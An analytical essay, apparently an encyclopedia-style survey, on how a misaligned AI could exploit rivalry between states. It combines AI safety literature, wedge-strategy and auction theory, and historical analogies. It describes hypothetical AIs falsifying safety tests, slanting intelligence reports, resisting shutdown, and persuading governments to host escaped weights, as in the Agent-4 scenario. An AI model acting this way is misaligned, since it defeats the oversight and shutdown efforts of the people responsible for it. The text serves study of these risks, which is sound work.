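# How a misaligned AI could exploit rivalry between states

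## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system with goals of its own could gain power, or avoid shutdown, by exploiting distrust between rival governments or companies. This concern draws on two fields that developed mostly separately. AI safety studies how AI systems come to do things nobody wanted, and part of international relations studies why states arm against each other and go to war. Nobody has yet found an AI system deliberately exploiting a rivalry between states, so the concern rests on arguments, some written scenarios, and indirect evidence from how present systems behave.

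In a hypothetical case, a company trains a capable model, sells access to it for a year, and then discovers that the model has been falsifying the results of its own safety tests. The company orders a shutdown and deletes its copies. But a rival government stole a copy some months earlier and now uses it, with good results, to find flaws in the government's own networks and help design its missiles. When a warning arrives from the company's home country, the rival's officials have to decide whether it is true or an attempt to talk them out of their best tool by the people who would gain most if they gave it up. They ask to see the test results. The company's government refuses because the results would reveal too much about its other systems, and the rival keeps running its copy.

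So far the model has done nothing to cause this. The case becomes exploitation once the model acts on the situation. For example, it might learn of the warning and begin to slant its intelligence summaries to emphasize the rival's progress, so that its hosts feel less able to do without it.

### Misalignment, weights and control

The model in this story is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by programming in goals directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to collect it. Training also shapes what a system does without revealing why, and many different goals can produce the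 same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. Testing is of limited help, since the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A misaligned system could harm people without being hostile to them, for example by using up resources they need.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. A host state is a government that runs a misaligned AI, knowingly or not, on computers under its jurisdiction.

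Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct, confine or stop it. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, described the extreme version to the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), where a system's pursuit of its objectives gives it reason to resist being turned off. The invented case is milder, because the host state could still cut the power at any time, but in one way more awkward, because that state does not want to stop the system. The company does want to stop it but lost control on the day of the theft, even though every copy in its own hands obeyed the shutdown order.

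Strategic stability, a term from the nuclear age, is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why advanced AI could weaken it. Automated warfare leaves less time for decisions. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same balance of power and each think that it is ahead. Either government may also fear that its rival is about to gain a permanent lead. However, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could increase stability.

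### Why an AI might seek power

The scenario also needs a reason for the model to care whether it keeps running. Lukas Gloor gives the usual one in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An AI that pursues a goal over a long period will stop working towards it if someone switches the AI off or retrains it to pursue something else. It is also more likely to succeed if it has more money, computing power and skill. So systems with very different final goals should converge on the same few intermediate ones, and Gloor lists four: preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gathering resources.

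He adds, however, that an AI need not care about the survival of any particular copy. If another copy with the same goal is running elsewhere, shutting down the original does little to hinder that goal. A copy in a foreign data centre could therefore protect the goal against the original's shutdown.

The main doubt about the argument is that it shows power is useful, but not that a given system would find it worth pursuing. An attempt to gain power takes effort and can fail, and if discovered it could lead to the very shutdown the system wanted to avoid. Gloor assumes that AI systems will be maximisers, in the way that a chess program looks for the best move it can find rather than settling for a decent one. A system with modest or short-lived goals might not seek power at all. Rendall and colleagues leave the matter open. They cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who thought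 it did not justify extreme confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a survey from the same year in which 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though a survey of researchers' opinions is only indirect evidence about AI.

A misaligned AI that defied a united humanity would probably lose, and a capable one would presumably recognize this and behave. It might decide differently if states were rivals and one government were willing to shelter it.

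### From one human player to two

Arguments about misalignment often treat humanity as a single player. In Gloor's essay, "humans" might pull the plug, and the AI seeks dominance over "humanity" to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues call the same contest a security dilemma, their field's term for a situation in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. Humans fear that the AI will get the upper hand, the AI expects that they may shut it down, and each has some reason to move first even if both would rather cooperate.

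Strategic analysis usually assumes at least two human players who fear each other. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how competition between the United States and China would change once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models that competition as a series of games, then adds misalignment as one of several mounting risks that might give the players reason to cooperate. In such a model, misalignment is a hazard that can hurt both players but does not choose between them.

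Combining the two pictures gives three players, with the AI as a third party, an actor outside a rivalry that can gain from it. Each government then has to decide for itself whether to switch the AI off, considering what the other will do, because a government that shuts down its most capable system loses whatever that system was doing for it while the rival's keeps running. So besides asking whether humans could stop the AI, we have to ask which humans would want to and what they would lose if the others did not follow.

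The fourth of five problems in Mitre's testimony is an AGI with enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". The fifth is the instability that comes from nations and companies racing for dominance, where mistaken beliefs about a rival's capabilities could matter as much as the capabilities themselves. Mitre does not discuss what such an AGI might do with the fears that this race creates.

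### Five scenarios that are easy to confuse with this one

In this scenario, an AI has aims that no human intended it to have, and it gains an advantage because two groups of humans distrust each other. Several better-known dangers have one of these features or come close to having both.

A race between states can lower safety standards. Rendall and colleagues argue that a contest to be first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would leave less time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and encourage secrecy. None of this requires the AI to know that states exist. The race can produce a misaligned system, which may then exploit the same rivalry. These two problems need different remedies, because careful testing before release might catch a flaw that the race would have let through, but it does nothing about a copy already at work abroad.

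A government can also do great harm with an AI that does exactly what it is told. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use first among its four categories of risk. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates malicious use by a state in a set of scenarios where China spreads its influence by offering surveillance technology abroad and replaces low-skilled workers with loyal AIs. Other states may strongly object, but they know which government to bargain with and deter.

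Much the same holds for a coup by people using AI, the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. The danger there is that one person in charge of a leading AI project could take power using millions of AI systems that work for him or her. These systems could develop autonomous weapons without any human workers who might raise the alarm, or hack robots that a state's military had already deployed.

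An accident can escalate without any AI intending it to. Rendall and colleagues describe some of the factors that could contribute: commanders who rely too heavily on automated judgements, floods of machine-generated data in a crisis, and a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised it. From the outside, such an accident could look identical to a deliberate provocation by a misaligned system. Investigators would need the system's logs to tell the two apart, and the state that holds the logs may not want to share them.

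The last case is an AI that can defeat everyone. One of Gloor's examples is a superintelligence that poses as the head of a biology laboratory and has unwitting assistants produce a deadly virus. An AI that powerful needs no human protector and gains little from divisions among its opponents. Exploiting rivalry makes most sense for a weaker AI that a joint effort could stop but that is useful enough for a government to want. Nobody knows how long AI would stay in that middle range. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay treats two paths beyond human-level ability as plausible, one that takes less than a year and one that takes several years to decades. On the faster path, there might be little time to bargain with anyone.

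### How the idea developed

The idea of an AI that turns to a foreign government goes back at least to Gloor's essay. Gloor was replying to people who thought that humans could always pull the plug, and listed things a superintelligent AI might do to prevent it. One item, listed under backup plans, is for the AI to send its source code abroad with directions for building it, preferably to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". The AI promises to help them attain world domination if they build a second version of it and give that version access to all their strategic resources. Gloor presumably had in mind a weak or cornered state, which might prefer the risk of building an unfamiliar AI to its other prospects. Today the AI would also have to send its weights, since source code alone does not reproduce a trained model.

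This argument is thin. It is one example in a list that Gloor calls less creative than what a real superintelligence would devise, and he does not ask why a government would believe the promise or give so much in return. Still, it contains the central idea that an AI may escape with the help of a human government that believes it is acting in its own interest.

Pavel and colleagues examined AI as a political actor nine years later. They drew eight scenarios from published work and 26 interviews, and chose them for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood. In "The AGI Coup", companies race to build AGI, hurry through the safeguards, and deploy their systems in chip design, software and the armed forces. Firms and states that hold back fall behind. The AGIs coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals, and become so essential that people cannot turn them off even after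 noticing that they misbehave. A coalition under AGI control becomes the dominant power in the world.

The scenario rests on four assumptions: that capable AI can come to seek goals against humanity's interest, that human oversight and technical safeguards fail to prevent it, that AGIs can and will collude, and that together they can overthrow governments. To support the first, the paper cites systems that learned unintended goals in training. It acknowledges that it assumes more collusion than research has shown, and it does not try to explain how the coup itself would happen.

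In "The AGI Coup", rivalry matters only early on, when it pushes everyone to hand over more and more to the AGIs. The AGIs never play one state against another. They have leverage over everybody at once, meaning that they can obtain concessions because refusing would leave the other side worse off. A misaligned AI that exploited rivalry would need leverage over only one host, and much of that leverage would come from the host's fear of its rival. It would not need every other AGI to join in. But it would need the humans to stay divided even after some of them had learned of the danger, which "The AGI Coup" does not require.

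Rendall and colleagues brought loss of control over AI into international-relations theory in October 2026. They argue that a race to superintelligence carries a "triple risk": a country may lose the race, the race may set off a war, and everyone may lose control of the winning AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. In their view, an analysis that omits the third is drastically incomplete. A state with a decisive lead could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy with itself at the top, but if its AI escapes control, the AI may take that place instead.

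Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, as the paper notes, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. The reply is that his plan assumes a lot: that China would not attack first, that it would then accept American terms or submit to force without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. The reply seems stronger to me, though it counts more against his plan than against racing in general.

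The paper is mainly about how a race between states could produce an AI that nobody controls, and less about how such an AI might then use the rivalry. It covers the three-player case only briefly, and quotes Gloor's remark about foreign governments without the condition attached to the offer.

### The argument in four steps

The case for taking that question seriously runs as follows.

1. Rivalry gives the AI something to sell. A government that fears falling behind will value code-breaking, weapons design or intelligence, and what the AI wants in return may be no more than computing power and permission to keep running.
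2. Rivalry gives it cover. When something goes wrong, each side already has a suspect. Misattribution, which means blaming a state for an act that an AI system carried out without that state's orders, then comes easily. And a true warning from a rival sounds much like a false one, unless it comes with a costly signal, an action that is believed because a dishonest actor would find it too expensive to take.
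3. Rivalry may give it partners. If both sides run advanced AI systems, those systems might help each other against their hosts. This is the most speculative step, since two misaligned systems need not want the same thing.
4. Rivalry prevents joint containment. Shutting down a system that exists in several countries is a weakest-link problem, a collective task whose result depends on the participant that does least. One host that refuses is enough to keep the system alive.

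The first three steps describe separate routes to power, and an AI might need only one of them. The fourth step determines whether the AI keeps that power. Governments that could act together would stop buying, compare their evidence and switch off every copy of the AI they could find. The argument therefore fails if rival governments can cooperate on this one task while still distrusting each other about everything else.

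## How a third party gains from two rivals

How much a government will give an AI system depends on what it expects to happen if it gives nothing. It would lose the work the AI could have done for it, and if it has a rival, the AI might do that work for the rival instead. The AI can therefore ask for more when the government has a rival, even though the AI is no more capable.

Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions because the other side would lose more by refusing them than by making them. The other side will concede up to the point where the two losses are equal. Nobody has to make a threat, since a government may work out for itself that its rival would welcome the AI system it is about to turn away.

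To have leverage over a government, an AI must be able to withhold something, either by refusing openly or by doing a job badly in ways that its users fail to notice. If the government can run a copy of the model and get its best work on any task, it need not give the AI anything in return, however useful the AI is.

### Waiting for a quarrel or starting one

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), the German sociologist Georg Simmel distinguished two ways an outsider can gain from a division between two others. He called an outsider who benefits from an existing quarrel the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the rejoicing third". An outsider who stirs up the quarrel on purpose practises *divide et impera*, or divide and rule. Simmel admitted that the two cannot always be separated in real life.

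A rejoicing third can be quite weak when the two sides are almost equal, because a small addition to either one then decides the outcome. This is why small parliamentary parties can dictate terms to large ones. By the same logic, an AI would have most to offer states that are closely matched. Simmel added that an outsider that might join one side but hasn't yet needs considerable strength of its own, as England had when it stood between France and Spain in the sixteenth century.

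It also matters whether the two parties were rivals before the outsider became involved. Two parties that fall out because both want the outsider's favour have nothing left to fight over once it has chosen. But if they were already enemies and want its favour in order to win, its choice may start the fighting. The United States and China were rivals before advanced AI existed, so a bargain between an AI and one of them would probably intensify their rivalry, and the other would still want help.

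Simmel's most complete example of the rejoicing third is the customer in a free market. Sellers compete to please customers and even try to guess their wishes, and only a coalition of the sellers could reverse this. An AI offering its services to rival governments would be a seller. If several systems from different developers could do the same work, the governments would have the leverage as customers. A misaligned AI gains from two rivals only while it offers something they can't get elsewhere, including from a slightly weaker but obedient model.

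Divide and rule takes more effort. Simmel described how the Incas split a conquered people into two halves and gave each its own magistrate, one ranked slightly above the other. The higher magistrate would insist on leading any joint revolt, and the lower was too close to him in rank to accept it. Venice rewarded people for denouncing one another, so that nobody planning a revolt could tell which of his friends worked for the state. In Simmel's view, an outsider who wants an actual fight does best by staying out of sight and choosing people already in a mood to quarrel.

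An AI looking for a state to host it would need only an existing quarrel between two governments. Starting one would be harder, because the AI would have to change what each government believes about the other. It would also have to hide its role from officials whose job includes detecting foreign manipulation, since getting caught would give the two governments a common enemy.

Once it has a host, though, the AI has a position to defend. Simmel counted this as a milder form of divide and rule, in which the outsider already has an advantage and tries to prevent the coalition that would end it. This is easier than starting a quarrel, because the rivals already distrust each other, but harder than waiting for one of them to seek the AI's help.

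The outsider loses its advantage when the two rivals unite, and sometimes a narrow agreement between them is enough. Simmel described how English shipbuilders fought carpenters, and masons fought roofers, over who had the right to do certain jobs. Each trade feared that another would do its work for less, and employers could push down pay by threatening to let that happen. The proposed remedy was a standard wage for each job, whichever trade did it, which would remove the threat even if the trades went on disliking each other. Two governments could likewise agree on what to do with an AI that has escaped its developer, even if they leave their other disputes unresolved.

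### Splitting a coalition

In international relations, the nearest equivalent to divide and rule is a wedge strategy, in which a state tries to prevent or break up a hostile alliance. The political scientist Timothy Crawford argued in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) that wedge strategies are most likely to have large effects when they use selective accommodation, which means offering one potential opponent concessions or compensation to detach it from the others. Germany did this in 1939, when it made a deal with the Soviet Union that kept it from siding with Britain and France.

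At a seminar held by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Crawford set out the questions that a divider should ask, which Lee (2022) summarises in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*. The divider has to decide who its main adversary is, which state it wants to influence, and whether it can outbid the adversary on the things that this state cares about most. It should also consider trying only to keep the state neutral, which may be easier than winning it over.

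A misaligned AI's main adversary would be its developer together with the developer's government, and the AI would want to influence any other state that might help them shut it down. It would only need such a state to stay out of the effort, not to fight on its side. Crawford makes a related point about NATO, whose rule of unanimity lets an outsider gain a great deal by winning over a single weak member. A plan to contain an AI would have the same flaw if it required every state's consent.

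The record of wedge strategies is mixed. Crawford's *The Power to Divide* compares eight attempts from the two World Wars, of which four succeeded and four failed. CNA's analysts looked at six later attempts by China and Russia to loosen American alliances and found one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States. Neither set is a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often wedges work in general. The states attempting these wedges were also all powerful, with more to offer and more ways to punish than a hunted AI would have at first.

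On the other hand, most of them had a harder job than an AI would, because they were trying to separate states that were allies or close to becoming allies. The United States and China are neither, and an AI would only have to stop them from cooperating on one narrow matter.

The CNA report agrees with Crawford that rewards generally work better than coercion. Izumikawa, another scholar of wedge strategies, objects that there are enough historical counterexamples to need explaining. He accepts that states trying to divide their opponents usually prefer rewards, but argues that they turn to coercion when they see a grave threat. An AI facing deletion would be in roughly that position. If coercion does tend to backfire, using it might lead the two states to unite against the AI.

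### What a seller can charge two frightened buyers

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) worked out how much a seller can gain when its customers fear one another. Their paper, *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, begins with Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but they paid Ukraine to give them up, mainly so that no one else could buy them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and President Clinton added a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled around $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

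In an ordinary auction, a buyer cares only about whether it gets the object and what it pays. Jehiel and colleagues also consider the harm a buyer suffers if someone else gets the object, which can depend on who wins. Staying out of the auction doesn't protect a buyer from this harm, since the seller may still sell to its rival. If the object is worth *v* to a buyer and the buyer loses *h* when its rival gets it, the buyer will pay up to *v* + *h* to win.

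Suppose exclusive use of an AI is worth 10 to each of two states, and each loses 6 if the other gets it. A state with no rival would pay at most 10. If two states are bidding and the price reaches 12, the winner would end at 10 − 12 = −2 and the loser at −6, so the loser does better by raising its bid. This continues until the price reaches 16, where the winner and loser both end at −6.

| Outcome | State A | State B | The AI receives |
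|---|---|---|---|
| Both states refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A buys at a price of 4 and B refuses | 6 | −6 | 4 |
| Both bid and A wins at 16 | −6 | −6 | 16 |

Both states would prefer the first row to the last. But if A expects B to refuse, A gains by buying at any price below 10. If A expects B to buy, A faces a loss of 6 and would pay up to 16 to prevent it. So at any price below 10, A wants to buy regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. The AI can strengthen this temptation by asking for very little at first.

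Jehiel and colleagues find the same weakness in their general model. All the buyers would gain by agreeing to stay away, but any one of them would then gain by breaking the agreement. Jehiel and colleagues also show that the buyers can do better if they can pay each other, unless one of them values the object very highly. In the example, B might pay A to keep refusing. However, a seller who expects such an agreement can design terms that tempt some of the buyers to leave it.

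A seller can also be paid for *not* selling, as Ukraine was. The seller tells each buyer that unless it pays, the object will go to its rival. With a harm of 6, each state would pay at most 6 to prevent this, for a total of 12, which is less than the 16 from a sale. If the harm were 12, the two payments would total 24, which is more than the 22 from a sale. With two such buyers, the seller does better by keeping the object whenever the harm is greater than the value. This is plausibly true of nuclear weapons, and might be true of an AI that was much better at attack than at anything else. Ukraine is not a clean test, because disarming also spared it the cost of maintaining a working arsenal, which one estimate put at over $5 billion a year.

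In a second version of the model, each buyer alone knows how much it values the object and how much its ownership would harm others. The seller can still charge buyers who get nothing. In one example, where values and harms vary at random between 0 and 1, every buyer pays at least 1/8, including those with no chance of winning. The seller may also make a sale that does more harm than good overall.

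### Where the model fits an AI badly

In the model, only one object is for sale, but an AI can be copied. Suppose the AI is worth 10 to each state even if the other also has it, and each still loses 6 when the AI serves the other. If both states buy, each ends at 4 before paying. A state that doesn't buy while its rival does ends at −6. Each would therefore pay up to 10, and the AI could collect 20 by serving both, compared with 16 for serving one. After paying, both states would again end at −6. This example goes beyond what Jehiel and colleagues prove, and it favors the AI by assuming that it is worth as much to each state when both have it. A tool for finding flaws in enemy networks, for instance, would be worth less once the enemy had used the same tool to repair them.

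Easy copying also makes it harder to sell exclusive service at all. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to the terms it announces, as Ukraine did by destroying missiles. It isn't obvious how an AI could prove that no copy of itself was working for the other side. A state that expected to share the AI would not bid 16 for sole use, even if it trusted the rest of the offer.

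In the model, the buyer pays the seller in money. An AI would have more use for computing power, on which it could run more copies of itself, and for access to networks, laboratories and officials. It might also want fewer checks on what it does. An official could grant any of these without thinking of it as compensation, because a system that designs missiles needs processors and data to do the job.

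Unlike paying money, giving a misaligned AI more autonomy by relaxing the checks on it also makes loss of control more likely, which would harm both states. A full account would add this damage to the −6, but neither state has much reason to count the harm to its rival.

### Cortés, Pizarro and other people's wars

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, dominated the region but had never conquered Tlaxcala, a small state surrounded by their territory. The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés and then joined him. In 1520 the Mexica drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and he retreated to Tlaxcala with what remained of his force. According to Spanish accounts, Mexica envoys then proposed an alliance with Tlaxcala against the foreigners. One Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept, but the others refused. The next year, tens of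 thousands of Tlaxcalans and other Indigenous soldiers helped Cortés take Tenochtitlan.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532, as a civil war over the Inca throne was ending. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother Huáscar. Pizarro captured Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, and the captive emperor had Huáscar killed, reportedly because he feared that the Spaniards would back his brother. Pizarro executed Atahualpa in 1533 and marched to Cuzco, where Huáscar's supporters received him as a liberator. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had put on the throne, raised a huge army against them in 1536, but by then they were too well established to dislodge.

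Both conquerors profited from quarrels they had not started. The Mexica offer to Tlaxcala was an attempt at joint refusal that failed because the Tlaxcalans feared their old enemy more than they feared the newcomers. In giving his order, Atahualpa reasoned much like a bidder in the auction. He was already the Spaniards' prisoner, but he still worried about what they might do for his rival.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, applied these cases to AI. He argued that a group could take over the world without starting with more power than everyone else combined or growing much faster than everyone else. The conquistadors did neither, but they had some advantages in technology and strategy, and local allies supplied most of their soldiers. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal.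 Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, as Kokotajlo notes, and had largely carried out the plan by 1513. The Portuguese also had a local partner, the ruler of Cochin, who was an enemy of the stronger city of Calicut.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. He later read more and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

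Disease probably made the American conquests much easier, but it does not fully account for them. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new Mexica ruler and a large part of the population, but it also killed Tlaxcalans, so it does not explain why one side won. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor whose death set his sons against each other, and in *predictions questions about conquistadors* Kokotajlo himself expected to conclude that disease had helped to start that war. Even if it did, Pizarro still needed to exploit the division. Afonso succeeded without any such epidemic.

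The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the familiar story of the conquest leaves out the Indigenous allies, who greatly outnumbered the Spaniards and had their own aims. From the Tlaxcalan point of view, the Spaniards were a useful addition to a war against the Mexica. Restall also disputes that the conquest was quick or complete, since large areas stayed outside Spanish control for generations. Part of the problem is that most early accounts come from the conquerors. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, published in an undergraduate history journal, points out that these accounts present the conquest as a just war.

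Restall's account makes the conquistadors less impressive, but I don't think it makes the precedent less worrying. Like Tlaxcala, a state that sheltered an AI would have its own aims and would think it was using the newcomer against an older enemy. It might be right for a time. Tlaxcala did defeat the Mexica, and the Spanish crown rewarded it with privileges that other Indigenous communities lacked, but it then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries. The balance of strength between the partners does weaken the precedent. Tlaxcala could have destroyed Cortés in 1520, but it could not have stopped Spain from sending somebody else. A state that can switch off an AI's computers may have firmer control over the AI than Tlaxcala had over the Spanish.

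Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. Hernando de Soto was with Pizarro in Peru and tried to repeat that conquest in North America from 1539. He seized local leaders and looked for rich kingdoms to plunder, but he died on the Mississippi and about half his men never returned. Only a handful of people survived Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition to Florida a decade earlier. Several small groups may have found no divided empire for each one that did. The successes show that such a takeover is possible, but we cannot estimate how likely it is without counting the failures.

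Finally, the conquerors had a home base. Ships brought Cortés horses, powder and men, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that Afonso had still more support from Portugal. Some of Cortés's reinforcements had originally been sent to arrest him. The governor of Cuba regarded him as a rebel and in 1520 sent Narváez after him with a larger force, but Cortés defeated Narváez and persuaded most of his men to change sides. An AI has no home country to send it supplies or reinforcements. The nearest equivalent would be copies running elsewhere, and each copy would also need a host.

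### North Korea between Moscow and Beijing

On 6 July 1961 Kim Il Sung signed a treaty in Moscow that committed the Soviet Union to defend North Korea if anyone attacked it. He then travelled to Beijing and signed a similar treaty with China on 11 July. Relations between the two powers had been worsening for several years, and neither wanted North Korea to side with the other.

This case may be closer to an AI's situation than the conquests are. North Korea was much weaker than either of its patrons and depended on them for aid. It needed only to survive and to stop its patrons from interfering in its affairs, not to conquer anyone. It also got commitments from both, like the AI that collects 20 by serving two customers at once.

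The period before the Sino-Soviet split offers a rough comparison. In September 1956, after Kim Il Sung had expelled critics from the party leadership, the Soviet Union and China sent a joint delegation to Pyongyang. Under pressure from both, he agreed to take the critics back. As relations between Moscow and Beijing worsened, they stopped applying joint pressure, and Kim completed his purge, even though North Korea had not become much stronger in those few years.

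The treaties also have explanations other than rivalry. The United States had a defence treaty with South Korea and troops there, and a military coup had brought a strongly anti-communist government to power in Seoul in May 1961. Both patrons would have had reason to protect North Korea even if they had been on good terms. Rivalry better explains why Kim could have both treaties without having to choose between the two patrons.

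The position also didn't protect him from having to choose later. When North Korea leaned towards China over the following years, the Soviet Union cut back its aid, and relations recovered only after Khrushchev lost power. A third party can offend one rival by appearing too close to the other. North Korea had its own army and territory, which helped it survive a patron's anger. An AI on a government's computers has no such protection unless it has already placed copies elsewhere.

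### Technology companies as brokers

Companies can also be the third party. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by Rendall and colleagues, call technology firms and their leaders "power brokers" in the US–China AI race. A company that sells AI benefits when its government fears falling behind. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such measures may well be good for the United States, but they would also benefit Meta.

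The closest human parallel to the auction is a plan that OpenAI reportedly discussed in 2017. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in *The New Yorker* in 2026 and discussed it in a Lawfare interview (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reportedly proposed roughly the opposite. According to the magazine's account, as relayed in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the company would have made money by getting rival governments, including those of China and Russia, to bid against each other.

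Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at its competitor Anthropic, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company. He said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". The same reasoning explains the bid of 16, in which a government pays partly for what it gets and partly to avoid being the one without it.

OpenAI disputes the account, calling the description of the discussions "ridiculous" and saying that people had at most exchanged high-level ideas about encouraging cooperation between nations. *The New Yorker* says that it reviewed documents from the time, that the "countries plan" was popular with executives, and that they dropped it only after employees talked of resigning. Nobody carried out the plan, so it doesn't show whether governments would have paid. It does suggest that people who expect to own something rival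 states will want readily think of this strategy.

A seller can make buyers more afraid. Landymore also reports, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeatedly told US intelligence officials from 2017 onwards that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When officials asked for his source, he said he had heard things. One official who looked into the claim concluded it was just a sales pitch. If that official was right, making the claim would be a small step from profiting from a rivalry towards deepening it, and an AI that wrote intelligence reports would have many more chances to do the same.

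OpenAI's later dealings with governments look more conventional. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other states build AI infrastructure, and said that many of them had asked for it (OpenAI, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that the company's Chris Lehane spoke of a moment when the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. OpenAI uses the rivalry to promote the programme, but it has openly taken one side and does not offer to work for the other.

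Governments have familiar ways to limit a company's freedom to act as a broker. They can tax it, restrict its exports or prosecute its executives. Its own staff may also object, as OpenAI's reportedly did. A misaligned AI running in a foreign data centre would have no staff to threaten resignation, and only the government that had decided to keep it would have direct power over it.

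## Offering services to one side

A misaligned AI whose developer has turned against it needs somebody else's computers. It could get them by working for a government that would rather use the AI than see it shut down. For this to give the AI lasting power, five things have to be true:

1. The AI can reach a government that its developer does not control, and that government can run a copy.
2. The AI can deliver something that the government wants and cannot get elsewhere.
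3. The government believes that the AI can and will deliver it.
4. The government fears its rival more than it fears the AI.
5. Hosting gives the AI power that lasts, so the government cannot simply use it for a while and then switch it off.

The argument fails if any one of these assumptions is false. But an AI that could approach many governments would need only one to accept, so an offer that nearly all of them would refuse might still succeed. If 30 governments each had a 5 per cent chance of accepting and decided independently, the chance that at least one accepted would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. Real governments would watch one another and see much of the same evidence, so the true figure could be a lot lower.

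### Agent-4 looks for a host

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes such an offer in detail. It is a variation on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In one ending of that scenario, a misaligned model called Agent-4 does not resist when its American developer shuts it down, but in the new version it resists.

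Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has long-term goals of its own. Researchers at its developer become suspicious, and after contested tests of its alignment, the US President orders the company to terminate every running copy. China, which has already stolen the model, uses it briefly and then freezes its own copies. By November 2027, Agent-4's weights are public, and any government with enough computing power can run it.

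Agent-4 then contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, not for being dangerous. It concedes that they have reason to distrust it, but says they should trust the Americans even less, because the United States will have superintelligence within a year and could then make every other country a permanent client state. It says that with its help, they could match American technology and weapons for a time and press the United States to halt its AI development. It promises that they could see everything it does and shut it down if it ever acted against their national interest, and warns that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that its abilities are useful for personal and political gain.

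This message is shrewd because the AI is asking leaders to compare two dangers rather than to trust it, and its promise of an off-switch makes the danger of using the AI look reversible.

The United States responds by threatening any government that hosts Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and wide trade restrictions. Countries that turn Agent-4 away can share 15 per cent of America's AI computing power and use it to run Elara-3, another American company's model, which appears to be aligned. In return, they must let American inspectors search their large data centres for traces of Agent-4. The United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors and gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees its AI development.

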